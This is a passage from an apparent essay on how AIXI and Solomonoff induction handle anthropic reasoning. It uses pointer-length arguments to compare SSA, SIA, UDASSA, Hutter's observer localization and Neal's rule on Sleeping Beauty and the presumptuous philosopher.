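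Christiano anticipated part of this. An agent cannot simulate a world that contains it, so it can check Model 1 against the output wire at nearly every step but Model 2 only occasionally, and it might favour Model 1 for that reason. He thought this protection was fragile, because a sensible reasoner should give a fair probability to the physical model being exactly right, even if it cannot run the whole calculation. He also argued that an agent able to observe its own hardware would lose most of its reason to prefer Model 1. That bears on Wyeth's training scheme, in which engineers teach the agent about its hardware by interfering with it. Wyeth expects the agent to keep believing in its own control wherever its actions get through, because its choices remain hard to predict from physics. Which of them is right depends on how an approximation of AIXI should treat a calculation that it believes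 in but cannot carry out. AIXI's theory does not cover this case, because it assumes unlimited computation.

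## How a hypothesis about the world comes to include a location

The main reply to the objection is that AIXI cannot avoid hypotheses about location, because it keeps only programs that print its own stream of percepts. A program that simulates a world of billions of people can print that stream only if it also has a pointer that specifies where to read the percepts and their format.

If $W$ is the part of the program that generates the world and $s$ is the pointer, the weight of the whole hypothesis is about

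$$w(W,s)\approx 2^{-[K(W)+K(s\mid W)]},$$

where $K(s\mid W)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the pointer once the world program is available. For an agent that acts, the pointer must also specify where its actions enter the world. The 10,000 bits in Christiano's despair argument were a pointer of this kind.

Suppose AIXI has three hypotheses left and is about to see the colour of a wall. In World A, Ann sits in a red room and Bob in a blue one. In World B, Cara sits alone in a red room. The bit counts in this example are invented.

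| Hypothesis | Bits for the world | Bits for the pointer | Total | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, from Ann's position (red) | 500 | 20 | 520 | 2 |
| World A, from Bob's position (blue) | 500 | 20 | 520 | 2 |
| World B, from Cara's position (red) | 503 | 18 | 521 | 1 |

Before it looks, AIXI gives red a probability of 3/5 and World A a probability of 4/5. If the wall is blue, only Bob's program remains, so World A is certain. If the wall is red, Bob's program is ruled out and the other two keep their weights of 2 and 1, so the probability of World A falls to 2/3. Learning who it is changes the probabilities AIXI gives to the two worlds, without any special rule. The black beard in the incubator has a similar effect.

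### UDASSA

The idea of penalizing a hypothesis for the bits needed to specify a location came out of a mailing list about whether all possible universes exist. Wei Dai's *ANNOUNCE* (1998) invited people to join the list, and one of his opening questions was what prior a person should have over which universe she is in. Five months later, Dai's *possibilities for I and Q* (1998) compared several ways of assigning probability to "observer-instants", the momentary states of observers.

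Two of Dai's options assign probability to worlds first, then to the observer-instants in them. One gives every observer-instant the full prior weight of its world, which amounts to SIA. Dai rejected it immediately because a very short program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print a number that encodes any given observer-instant, so worlds of this kind would get nearly all the probability. The other option divides a world's weight equally among its observer-instants, which amounts to SSA. This prevents the counting program from dominating, but the result depends heavily on what counts as an observer. Neither option is defined for a world with infinitely many observer-instants.

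Dai's remaining proposal encodes the observer-instant as a string of bits and applies the universal prior directly to that string rather than to worlds. The counting program is then harmless, because a program that prints only your observer-instant has to specify where in the count to find it, and that takes about as many bits as writing the observer-instant out.

Hal Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, explained why worlds are still involved. He guessed that the shortest program for printing something as complicated as a moment of human experience consists of two short programs, one that runs a universe and one that locates the observer in it. His *Summary of UDASSA* presents the resulting view under its current name. "UD" stands for "universal distribution", another name for the universal prior, and "ASSA" stands for "absolute self-selection assumption", which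 says that you should regard your present moment of experience as randomly selected from all such moments. In UDASSA, the universal prior sets the odds of that selection.

Finney also assumed that only patterns of information exist. AIXI's prior doesn't require this, and someone who believes in ordinary physical objects can use the same arithmetic. Finney admits that UDASSA seems to allow that you might be a table or the number 3, and he deals with this by considering only things of roughly our own complexity. AIXI doesn't have this difficulty because its percepts rule out such candidates. A pointer to a table may be short, but a program using it would print the wrong bits.

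A difference that matters more for prediction is that UDASSA assigns weights to separate moments, while AIXI's programs print a whole stream. In UDASSA, each moment needs its own pointer, including a date. In AIXI, a program that has located Ann can follow her from one moment to the next with a short rule. A program that reads Ann's percepts until noon and Bob's afterwards needs extra bits for the time of the switch and for Bob's position. If those come to 30 bits, AIXI puts the odds of the switch at about one in a billion. It therefore expects to remain the same observer, which does not follow from UDASSA alone.

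Christiano arrived at the same idea independently in 2011, according to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the idea's history. In a comment on Christiano's first post about it, *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Dai wrote that it had been his main approach to anthropic reasoning until he gave it up for updateless decision theory.

One of Dai's reasons also applies to AIXI. In *is induction unformalizable?*, he imagines aliens selling black boxes that they say can tell whether any given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. Scientists test a sample box in every way they can and find nothing wrong, but an AI built on UDASSA refuses to allow the sale because its prior gives such a device zero probability, whatever the evidence. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, still thought the theory useful as a step toward a more general account of rationality.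 His other objection, in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, was that decisions should weigh the outcomes he cared about, not his own chances of being in one universe or another. Neither objection shows that a hypothesis can omit the pointer.

### Hutter's complete theories

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) came to the same decomposition through the philosophy of physics. He observes that as cosmology moved from an Earth-centred model to a Sun-centred one, and then to billions of galaxies and perhaps many universes, each step left people in a more arbitrary place. Better predictions justified the early steps, but he argues that predictive power falls to zero if theorists go too far in this direction.

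His extreme case is what he calls an All-a-Carte universe, an endless string made by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. A tiny program can print this string, and somewhere it contains a complete record of our universe. But the string is useless for prediction unless you know where in it you are. If the record of our universe is the string $u$, then $u$ is also a binary number and is the $u$-th entry in the list, so giving its position is the same as writing it out.

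So Hutter counts the location as part of the theory. In his account a complete theory is a pair $(q,s)$, where $q$ is a program that generates a universe and $s$ is a program that takes this universe as input and returns what the observer perceives. Of all the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, he picks the one that minimises

$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s).$$

AIXI differs only in that it also keeps the longer pairs, with lower weight. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) later named this principle "Hutter Observer Localization".

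A Sun-centred model of the planets has simpler laws than an Earth-centred one, but it needs a longer observer program to convert the planets' positions into what astronomers see from Earth. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if the bits saved on its laws outnumbered the extra bits in its observer program.

Hutter also estimates how many bits it takes to specify a person's location. He guesses that about $3\times10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so the Sun's place in a list of stars by date of birth takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth takes 3 more, and picking out one of seven billion people takes another 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that (16,000 bits) if written as compactly as possible. Even then, location makes up less than 1% of the combined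 length.

The figure of 111 is too low, because the program can't sort stars or people until it has a definition of a star and of a person. Coordinates don't require these definitions. Dividing the observable universe into brain-sized cells and picking one takes about 280 bits, and picking a tenth-of-a-second interval since the Big Bang takes about 60 more. The program must still turn the state of a brain or a camera into a stream of percepts, which could easily take more bits than everything else in the pointer. But even 10,000 bits would be a modest addition to Hutter's larger estimate for physics.

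His conclusion that a large universe adds few bits to a hypothesis seems right. Specifying a location takes only about ten more bits in a universe with a thousand times as many places to be. This makes one of Finney's predictions from UDASSA look weak. He expected the universe to be not much bigger than humans need to exist, but slightly simpler laws in a larger universe would easily outweigh the ten extra bits.

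Finney worried more about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Branches split off constantly, so a pointer that recorded the outcome of every split would be enormous. He wondered whether this was evidence against many worlds, and even whether quantum events might come from a short program whose output only looks random.

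Hutter's treatment of chance suggests a less drastic answer. If a theory gives the actual observations $o$ a probability of $P(o)$, he adds $|\log_2 P(o)|$ bits to the length of the two programs. He adds the same number of bits for a theory with one world and real chance as for a many-worlds theory whose pointer picks a branch at random with the usual quantum probabilities, because $P(o)$ is the same in both. Only outcomes that affect the percepts matter, so the observer need not specify whether an atom decayed in a distant galaxy if nobody ever notices.

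Hutter gives a reason for measuring hypotheses by program length. He assumes that every program of up to $L$ bits is equally likely to be the one that generates our universe. An $l$-bit program can be padded to $L$ bits in about $2^{L-l}$ ways with junk that the machine never reads. A program one bit shorter has twice as many padded versions, so choosing uniformly among programs favours simple universes. He calls this universal self-sampling and contrasts it with SSA, which samples only among observers. His proof leaves out the pointer because it assumes an observer who sees the entire universe, but the padding argument works for any program that prints the percepts, including one with a pointer.

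### Two assumptions behind the formula

Adding the bits for the world to the bits for the pointer relies on two assumptions. The first is that the program simulates a world and then extracts percepts from it. The second is that the program's text divides the same way, into one part for the world and another for the pointer, so that we can compare two pointers while holding the world fixed. A program could satisfy the first assumption without satisfying the second.

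The best argument that the computation simulates a world is that the obvious alternative is a much longer program. *Summary of UDASSA* contrasts the two-part program with one hard-wired to produce a particular observer, which must contain all the information about that observer. The same is true of percepts, since a single phone photograph is usually far larger than the 20,000 bytes that Hutter allows for physics. A program that lists percepts directly grows with each new photograph, whereas the laws of physics do not, although chance events add bits to both kinds of program.

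This rules out a plain list, but a long stream of percepts might have another short description that nobody has thought of and that contains no world. We should expect such a description in simple settings. If AIXI has only ever played chess, the shortest program for its percepts is probably the rules of chess and a model of the opponent, without a wider world. A world and a pointer become the shortest explanation only when the percepts are rich enough to require both.

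The theorems about Solomonoff induction guarantee only that its predictions converge on the truth, so we can't conclude that it will settle on an external world just because we are in fact observers in one. An external world may be intuitively the simplest explanation of our experience, but intuitive simplicity need not match program length on an arbitrarily chosen machine. The assumption that Solomonoff induction favors an external world seems likely to hold for an agent with senses and a history like ours, though nobody has proved it.

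Dividing the text is useful mostly because it makes the bits easier to count. The length of a two-part program is an upper limit on the shortest length, but a shorter program might interleave the parts or use the same bits twice. For example, the bits that encode the laws of physics might, when read as a number, happen to be the address of a particular room. An instruction to reuse those bits as an address would then locate that room in a few bits, but locating the room next door would require a separate address.

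The formula can handle this example because $K(s\mid W)$ counts only the bits needed to specify the pointer once the world program is available. More generally, the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity implies that the shortest program that produces both a world and a pointer is as long as the shortest program for the world plus the extra bits for the pointer, up to a constant. Interleaving the two therefore cannot save more than that constant.

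The constant may still matter. Twenty bits change a weight by a factor of about a million, more than enough to reverse the order of two pointers of similar length. The theorem also concerns programs that produce a world and a pointer, while AIXI's programs only have to print percepts. If a program prints them without specifying a definite world or place, the theorem can't divide it into a world and a pointer. So whether a program's text can be divided this way depends partly on whether its computation simulates a world.

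### What built approximations can represent

Nobody can run AIXI, so an engineer will want to know whether an approximation also has hypotheses with pointers. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI, the first approximation that was practical to run. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) still cites it as its example of practical work on the problem. MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining all of them, and it replaces the mixture over programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees.

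A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits of the history. Starting with the latest bit and working backwards, it follows one branch for each bit until it reaches a leaf. The leaf keeps a count of what came next on earlier occasions. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its probability for another one is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

The trees have a maximum depth $D$, so they cover every process in which the next bit depends on at most the last $D$ bits. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same agent, notes that the prior penalises large trees. A tree's weight is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of its nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. This penalty resembles AIXI's preference for short programs, but the trees don't simulate a world, so they contain no pointer to a place in one.

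This limits what the agent can predict. Imagine a building with a red room and a blue room. On each visit the agent enters one of them at random and briefly sees the colour of the wall, and then the lights go out for 200 bits. A click follows, and then a tone, which is high in the red room and low in the blue one. AIXI will learn the rule, since a short program can store the colour until the tone comes. If MC-AIXI has a maximum depth of 100, none of its trees can look back far enough to use the colour, so it will keep giving each tone a probability of about 1/2 however many visits it makes.

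With a maximum depth of 300, a tree could look back far enough to include the wall. But any tree that looks back more than 200 bits has more than 400 nodes, which gives it a prior weight below $2^{-400}$. Each correctly predicted tone at most doubles its odds against a small tree that guesses, so the agent would need roughly 400 visits to learn what room it is in from a wall it saw 200 bits ago. The tree's prior weight shrinks as the delay grows, whereas a program needs only a few bits to remember a colour.

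Veness and colleagues proved a version of AIXI's guarantee for their agent, MC-AIXI: it predicts well if some model in its class does. When the agent fails, as in the building with a depth of 100, its class contains no good model. MC-AIXI can still learn the regularities of the place it is in. If it stays in the red room and hears ten high tones after ten clicks, the relevant leaf gives another high tone a probability of 10.5/11, or about 95%. But it can't reason as AIXI did about Ann, Bob and Cara, because it has no model of the rooms it isn't in.

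More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs to predict roughly as Solomonoff induction would. Others have argued that large language models already approximate Solomonoff induction, but *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) denies this. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) continues work on the interactive case.

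Neural networks can represent far more than suffix trees. To continue a letter, a language model has to infer who is writing it, and often where and when, which is a kind of location. But training does not guarantee that the network weights possible locations by the length of the shortest pointer to each. If a network is trained on random programs, its training data may also contain no simulated worlds with observers, since programs that run only briefly cannot produce them. So a network might locate itself quite well in practice but still give different odds from AIXI in a puzzle where the answer depends on a few bits of pointer length.

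## Does the agent favour worlds with more copies of itself?

The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of observers in your situation, and AIXI's formula has no term for that number. But if a world contains several copies of the agent, a program can read the agent's percepts from several places, and each place gives AIXI another hypothesis. Whether these extra hypotheses make that world more probable depends on how many bits it takes to specify each copy.

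### The sum over pointers

Since the universal prior adds up every program that prints the right output, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out, the total weight of a world $W$ includes all the programs that simulate $W$ and then print exactly the agent's history. If $n$ places in $W$ receive exactly the agent's percepts, and the pointer to place $i$ takes $\ell_i$ bits, the total is

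$$w(W)\ \approx\ 2^{-K(W)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}2^{-\ell_i}.$$

If several pointers lead to the same place, each of them adds its own term.

The sum takes the place of the observer count in the other rules. If all pointers had the same length in every world, the sum would be proportional to $n$ and AIXI would match SIA. If pointers got longer as the number of copies grew, their extra length could cancel the effect of the extra terms. Both patterns can occur because there is more than one way to write a pointer.

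### Pointers that pick from a list

Suppose the program searches the world for places that fit some description, lists them, and picks one. The instructions for the search take $s$ bits. The program has already generated the world, so it can count the entries in the list, and if there are $n$ of them it needs a further $\log_2 n$ bits to pick one. If every entry matches the agent's percepts, the sum is

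$$n\cdot 2^{-(s+\log_2 n)}=2^{-s}.$$

The number of copies has dropped out. Twice as many copies give AIXI twice as many hypotheses, each with half the weight.

In the incubator, suppose the world program takes $L$ bits, plus one bit for the coin. Heads produces only one observer, so that hypothesis takes $L+1$ bits. Tails produces two, and specifying which one the agent is takes another bit, so each of those hypotheses takes $L+2$ bits. The probabilities are therefore 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each observer after tails. When the light comes on and the agent sees that it has a black beard, it eliminates the white-bearded observer's program. The remaining weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so heads now has probability 2/3. SSA gives the same probabilities both before and after the light comes on.

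The blog post *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* gets the same split for an agent that may have been copied, depending on a coin toss. The agent assigns a 50% chance to not having been copied and 25% to being each of the two copies. The post then supposes that one particular copy is shot, and claims that the odds return to even because the survivor no longer needs a bit to specify which copy it is. A commenter pointed out the mistake. AIXI's hypotheses cover the whole history, including the dead copy, so the survivor's pointer still needs that bit. Surviving only eliminates the dead copy's program, which leaves 2/3 for not having been copied and 1/3 for being the surviving copy. A program could search only for someone who is alive after the shooting, but it would then need bits to specify the time.

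A list can also include observers whose percepts differ from the agent's. If only $n$ of its $N$ entries match, the sum becomes $2^{-s}\,n/N$, which is SSA's formula with the list as the reference class. The essay *anthropics without reference classes* objects that SSA applies no complexity penalty for specifying its class. In AIXI, the description of the class is part of the program, so classes that take longer to describe get less weight. AIXI also doesn't have to choose one class, because it sums over the programs for all of them.

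AIXI considers programs that use different reference classes, which limits the damage a badly chosen class can do. Neal considers the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. There are about $10^{21}$ bacteria for every human, so under SSA, with all intelligent beings as the class, the mere fact that you are human cuts the odds of the theory by a factor of $10^{21}$. In AIXI, a program that locates you in a list of all intelligent beings would need an index about 70 bits longer if the theory were true, which has the same effect. But another program could list only humans. If it takes, say, 30 more bits to describe humans than to describe intelligent beings, the odds of the theory fall by at most a factor of about a billion.

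### Pointers that give coordinates

A pointer can instead specify a position and a time, using the same number of bits $c$ for every place. The sum over $n$ copies is then $n\cdot 2^{-c}$, so a world with twice as many copies gets twice the weight. In the incubator, this agent gives heads a probability of 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 after seeing the black beard, as SIA does.

A small change in the wording of a pointer can switch between the two patterns. Suppose the incubator puts one observer in Room 0 after heads, and two observers in Rooms 0 and 1 after tails. If the pointer is "the observer in the room with this number", followed by a single binary digit, all three hypotheses are the same length and heads gets probability 1/3. If it is "an observer picked at random", the program needs no random bits after heads and one after tails, and heads gets 1/2. The story doesn't determine which instruction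 is shorter on a given universal machine.

Unlike SIA, AIXI has an upper limit on how much it can favour a crowded world. The machine must be able to tell where a pointer ends, so no valid pointer can be the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality says that for any set of binary strings with this property,

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\le 1.$$

To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin until the results spell out one of the strings. A string of $\ell_i$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell_i}$, and at most one string can come up, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

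A world's total weight therefore never exceeds $2^{-K(W)}$, no matter how many copies it holds. If coordinates take 30 bits, there are about a billion of them. A world with a single copy then has a sum of $2^{-30}$, so an equally simple world can be at most about a billion times as probable. In a universe like ours, this limit is very loose. Picking out a brain-sized cell and a tenth of a second takes about 340 bits by the earlier estimate, which allows a factor of $2^{340}$, or roughly $10^{102}$. The limit matters most for infinite worlds, where SIA's count has no finite value.

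### Sleeping Beauty with both kinds of pointer

AIXI adds up both kinds of pointer, so the shorter kind largely determines its answer. Suppose that a search for Beauty's wakings takes $s$ bits and that coordinates take 30. These figures are invented for illustration. Heads leaves one waking, which AIXI can reach by the search or by its coordinates. Tails leaves two wakings, each with its own coordinates, and picking either from the search results takes one extra bit. The probability of heads is then

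$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{2^{-s}+2^{-30}}{\big(2^{-s}+2^{-30}\big)+\big(2^{-s}+2\cdot 2^{-30}\big)}.$$

| Bits for the search ($s$) | Bits for coordinates | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0.500 |
| 28 | 30 | 0.455 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.400 |
| 32 | 30 | 0.357 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.333 |

AIXI is a halfer when the search program is short and a thirder when it is long. Most of the shift between these positions happens over a few bits of program length, and switching to a different universal machine can easily change program lengths by more than that. AIXI therefore has no single answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem unless one kind of pointer is much shorter than the other on every reasonable machine.

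The same result appears in *anthropics without reference classes*, which considers a rule that weights each observer by the length of the shortest program that locates it. The probability of heads is 1/3 if the program locates each waking by its coordinates, and 1/2 if it locates Beauty and then uses an extra bit to specify the day. According to the essay, an exact search over all possible encodings would probably give something in between. It also mentions a remote possibility that the wakings after tails are easier to locate than the one after heads, which would bring the probability below 1/3.

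Which kind of pointer is shorter depends on what else is in the world. A commenter on *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* compares two extremes. In the first, you are the only human in a universe of paperclips. A short program can find you by looking for a place with more hydrogen than iron, and if somebody copies you, each copy takes one more bit to locate. AIXI then reasons according to SSA. In the second, the universe is so full of interesting things that no program that searches for you is shorter than one that gives your coordinates. Copying you then adds a second address of the same length, and you should think it 2/3 likely that you have been copied.

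This standard favours 1/2 for an incubator in an otherwise empty world, but seems to favour 1/3 for an experiment in an ordinary city. A program could list every human waking over the two days of Beauty's experiment. The list would have about 16 billion entries, so picking one would take 34 bits. Tails adds one entry, which barely changes the list's length but doubles the number of entries that belong to Beauty. This gives heads a probability of 1/3. Neal makes the corresponding point about SSA, whose answer also moves to about 1/3 when the reference class includes everybody's wakings.

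A program that lists only Beauty's wakings still gives 1/2, but it dominates only if it can narrow down "a human waking" to "one of Beauty's wakings" in fewer than 34 bits, or about four typed characters. This might be possible if Beauty were next to a conspicuous landmark, but it seems unlikely for most people.

Memory has the opposite effect, because AIXI's programs must print Beauty's entire past. A program for the Monday waking can continue reading her percepts from Sunday night into Monday. A program for the Tuesday waking has to skip Monday, because her record no longer contains it. If the instruction to skip a day takes 5 bits, the three wakings have relative weights of 1, 1 and 1/32, and the probability of heads is 32/65, or about 0.49, even though the agent uses coordinates. The skip might need no extra bits if the pointer follows the physical traces of her memories instead of the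 clock, since after the drug those traces continue from Sunday's. AIXI as defined never loses any of its record, so applying it to Beauty requires deciding how to represent the drug.

Another commenter on the same post holds that Solomonoff induction gives the thirder answer. The argument starts from the halfer's count, in which the Monday waking after tails takes one more bit to specify than the waking after heads, because "heads" already implies Monday. But "Tuesday" already implies tails, so the Tuesday waking should take no more bits than the waking after heads. Only the Monday waking after tails needs both facts, and a program can state them in either order. Each of these two descriptions has half the weight of a one-fact description, so together they match it, and all three wakings are equally probable.

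Both descriptions should be counted, since AIXI sums over all programs. But the description lengths in this argument assume a machine that accepts the two facts in either order and can work out the coin from the day. A machine that always reads the coin first has one description for each waking, and gives the three wakings weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Any place also has many roundabout descriptions, such as "the one after the first" or "the one before the third". These change the odds between worlds only if they increase the weight of one world's places by a larger proportion than the other's, and no one has shown that they generally favour worlds with more copies of the agent.

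### A trillion copies

The same formula applies to the presumptuous philosopher's two theories, T1 and T2, but with larger numbers. First suppose that the theories are equally simple, and that T1 describes a world with one exact copy of the agent while T2 describes a world with a trillion.

A natural first attempt is to number the copies 1, 2, 3 and so on. Writing the number $k$ in binary takes about $\log_2 k$ bits, which gives copy $k$ a relative weight of $1/k$. The total for T2 is

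$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\ \approx\ \ln n+0.58,$$

which comes to about 28 when $n$ is a trillion. So AIXI would favour T2 by 28 to 1, far less than SIA's trillion to 1.

This estimate behaves strangely when both populations grow by the same factor. If T1 has ten copies and T2 has ten trillion, the advantage falls to about 10 to 1. If T1 has a trillion copies and T2 has a trillion trillion, it falls to 2 to 1. SIA gives the same answer in all of these cases because the ratio of the populations is the same.

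The estimate is also wrong because plain binary numbers are not a valid code. The number 1 is the beginning of 10, 11 and 101, so the machine cannot determine where a number ends. Kraft's inequality also rules out this code, since the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit.

A simple code that works puts a zero in front of a binary number for every digit after the first, so the first four numbers become 1, 010, 011 and 00100. The machine uses the leading zeros to determine how many digits to expect. The weights are now 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/32 and so on, which add up to exactly 1 over the infinite list. The first copy accounts for half of this total, so T2 has an advantage of less than 2 to 1, whether it has a trillion copies or a trillion trillion. If the program instead counts the copies and gives each one a 40-bit index, the advantage disappears.

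| How the pointer identifies a copy | Weight of $n$ copies relative to one | Heads in Sleeping Beauty | T2 against T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of $\log_2 n$ bits | 1 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| Number with leading zeros | Less than 2 | 4/9 | Just under 2 to 1 |
| Plain binary number (not a valid code) | About $\ln n+0.58$ | 2/5 | 28 to 1 |
| Coordinates of fixed length | $n$ | 1/3 | A trillion to 1 |

The last row assumes that coordinates have at least 40 bits, as otherwise there would be too few of them for a trillion copies.

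In Bostrom's story, however, the extra people are not copies of the philosopher and receive different percepts. To cover this case, suppose that a theory predicts $N$ observers and that chance events give each of them a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of receiving exactly the agent's percepts. AIXI includes a program for every outcome of the chance events, so the theory's weight depends on the pointer sum averaged over those outcomes. The expected number of matches is $N\varepsilon$. If the pointer picks from a list of all $N$ observers, the theory's weight is proportional to $N\varepsilon/N=\varepsilon$, so its population makes no difference. If the pointer uses coordinates instead, the weight is proportional to $N\varepsilon$, which favours the more populous theory. The agent's answer therefore depends on the pointer in the same way even if no two observers are alike.

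Coordinates, however, favour denser populations rather than larger ones. If T2 has a trillion times as many observers because its universe is a trillion times larger, its coordinates need 40 more bits, which cancels the gain. If its universe is the same size but more densely populated, the coordinates stay the same length and T2 gains the full factor of a trillion. The essay *anthropics without reference classes* reaches a similar conclusion, but warns that cleverer codes for large universes could prevent this cancellation.

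Neal also thinks that Bostrom's puzzle combines two cases that need separate answers. If the theories differ in the size of the universe, he believes no clear conclusion follows. If they differ in the density of observers, he thinks the preference for more observers may be well justified. His example compares Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets can form only in a narrow band of the galaxy with a rival theory that they can form anywhere. The table shows the odds in favour of the narrow-band theory if the band contains a twentieth of the galaxy's stars and the theories are otherwise equally plausible.

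| What the agent knows | Coordinates (as SIA) | List of inhabited planets (as SSA) |
|---|---|---|
| It lives on an Earth-like planet | 1 to 20 | 1 to 1 |
| Its star is also in the band | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Neal compares this to the theory that a certain fish lives only in acidic lakes. If you find the fish in a nearby lake you know is acidic, you have learned nothing about whether it also lives in other lakes. Likewise, finding people on a planet in the band should not favour the theory that people live only there. The comparison supports the coordinate agent and makes SIA's preference look much less presumptuous in this case. But AIXI will agree with Neal only if coordinates are the shorter pointers, regardless of whether they lead to the more sensible answer.

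### Neal's rule

AIXI counts only places that receive exactly its own percepts, which is the narrowest class of observers it could use. Neal's own method, full non-indexical conditioning, is equally strict about evidence. It uses everything you remember, even details that may prove irrelevant, such as the name of your kindergarten teacher. You then ask how probable each theory makes it that someone with all these memories exists, ignoring the indexical fact that this person is you.

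If a theory has $N$ observers, each with an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of having your memories, that probability is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\ \approx\ N\varepsilon\quad\text{when } N\varepsilon \text{ is small.}$$

The rule therefore gives the same results as SIA for ordinary populations, without needing a reference class. Unlike AIXI, it has no pointers. A possible world keeps its full weight if it contains at least one person with your memories and loses all of it otherwise, so a second exact copy doesn't change the world's weight.

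The difference shows up in Sleeping Beauty. Neal observes that her two wakings would never be exactly alike. On Monday a fly might crawl up the wall, and on Tuesday it might crawl down. Tails gives two chances for her exact experience to occur, so it is almost twice as probable after tails as after heads. If the probability of her exact experience on any one waking is $\varepsilon$, his rule gives

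$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^2\big)}=\frac{1}{3-\varepsilon}.$$

For a real waking, $\varepsilon$ is tiny and the answer is 1/3. If only the fly's direction could vary, $\varepsilon$ would be 1/2 and the answer 2/5. If the two wakings were certain to be identical, the answer would be 1/2. AIXI's answer does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With a list of Beauty's wakings it gives 1/2, because tails provides twice as many chances of a match but each pointer has half the weight. With coordinates it gives 1/3.

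Neal supports 1/3 by giving Beauty a companion. The experimenters wake a Prince in the same room on both days, whichever way the coin lands, and give him the same drug in between. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should put heads at 1/3, since her chance of being awake was 1 if the coin landed tails and only 1/2 if it landed heads. Beauty knows everything he knows and can discuss it with him, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree.

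An AIXI that uses lists would answer 1/2 in Beauty's place, with a list of her own wakings. In the Prince's place, with a list of his wakings, it would answer 1/3, because one of the two entries matches after heads and both match after tails. Two agents running the same algorithm in the same room would therefore agree on all the facts about the experiment and still disagree about the coin. If they used coordinates instead, both would answer 1/3. The disagreement counts against the idea that the halfer version is reasoning well, though it doesn't contradict any theorem about AIXI, because the two agents have different percepts and each uses only its own.

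The latest reply to Neal comes from astronomy. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, object that his rule inflates estimates of how much life the universe contains, much as the presumptuous philosopher does. They propose multiplying his probability that you exist by the probability that you would be the one selected from all the observers who exist. For small probabilities this gives

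$$N\varepsilon\cdot\frac1N=\varepsilon,$$

so population size cancels out. They describe their rule as equivalent to running a simulation of a universe, picking one of the resulting beings at random and reading out its details. This is precisely what an AIXI program with a list pointer does. Their disagreement with Neal thus corresponds to the choice between lists and coordinates, which AIXI leaves to program length.

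The new rule again needs a reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Size matters in Sleeping Beauty, where a class of only her own wakings gives heads a probability of 1/2 and a class of everybody's wakings gives about 1/3.

Neal's rule has a different problem. If the universe is so large that somebody almost certainly has your exact memories whatever the laws of physics, the probability in his rule is close to 1 for every theory, so your observations cannot favour one theory over another. In an example from *anthropics without reference classes*, life-friendly universes are vastly more common than hostile ones under one theory, and the reverse is true under another. If there are enough universes, somebody is certain to see what you see under either theory.

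Neal avoids this by limiting his rule to universes where exact duplicates are unlikely. The restriction is mild, since he estimates that the universe would have to be larger than its observable part by a factor of about 10 to the power of 30 billion before a duplicate became likely. AIXI doesn't need the restriction, because a theory loses weight as it needs more bits to point to someone with AIXI's percepts. Some of these people will usually be easy to point to if they are common, but pointing to one takes many more bits if they arise only through rare accidents.

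So a pointer's length can matter more than the number of places that match. Cosmologists worry about Boltzmann brains, observers that form from random fluctuations with false memories of an orderly past. If these vastly outnumber ordinary observers, simple counting implies that you are almost certainly one of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites work by Hutter and Müller showing that observers who use a universal prior will take themselves to be ordinary, even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains.

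## Why identical observers get unequal weight

AIXI can give two observers in the same world different probabilities even if they have the same percepts. This happens whenever the pointer to one of them is shorter. SSA and SIA never do this, because within any one world they divide probability equally among everyone in your situation.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a world in which God has made a million copies of Joe and put each in a white room, with the rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. No Joe knows his room number. Carlsmith supposes that the shortest program for a Joe's percepts simulates the world and then looks in that Joe's room, which it identifies by its number in binary. His machine reads programs written in three symbols instead of two, so each extra symbol divides a program's weight by 3. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four (1010),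 so each Joe should think he is 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. Room 1,000,000 needs 20 digits, so it has less than a billionth of the weight of room 1.

Carlsmith tests these odds with a bet. God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and neither waking remembers the other. You care only about the waking you are in. The number 2 takes two binary digits, so room 1 has a probability of 75%. Somebody offers you $30 if you are in room 1, against a loss of $70 if you are in room 2. The bet looks worth taking, since

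$$0.75\times 30-0.25\times 70=5.$$

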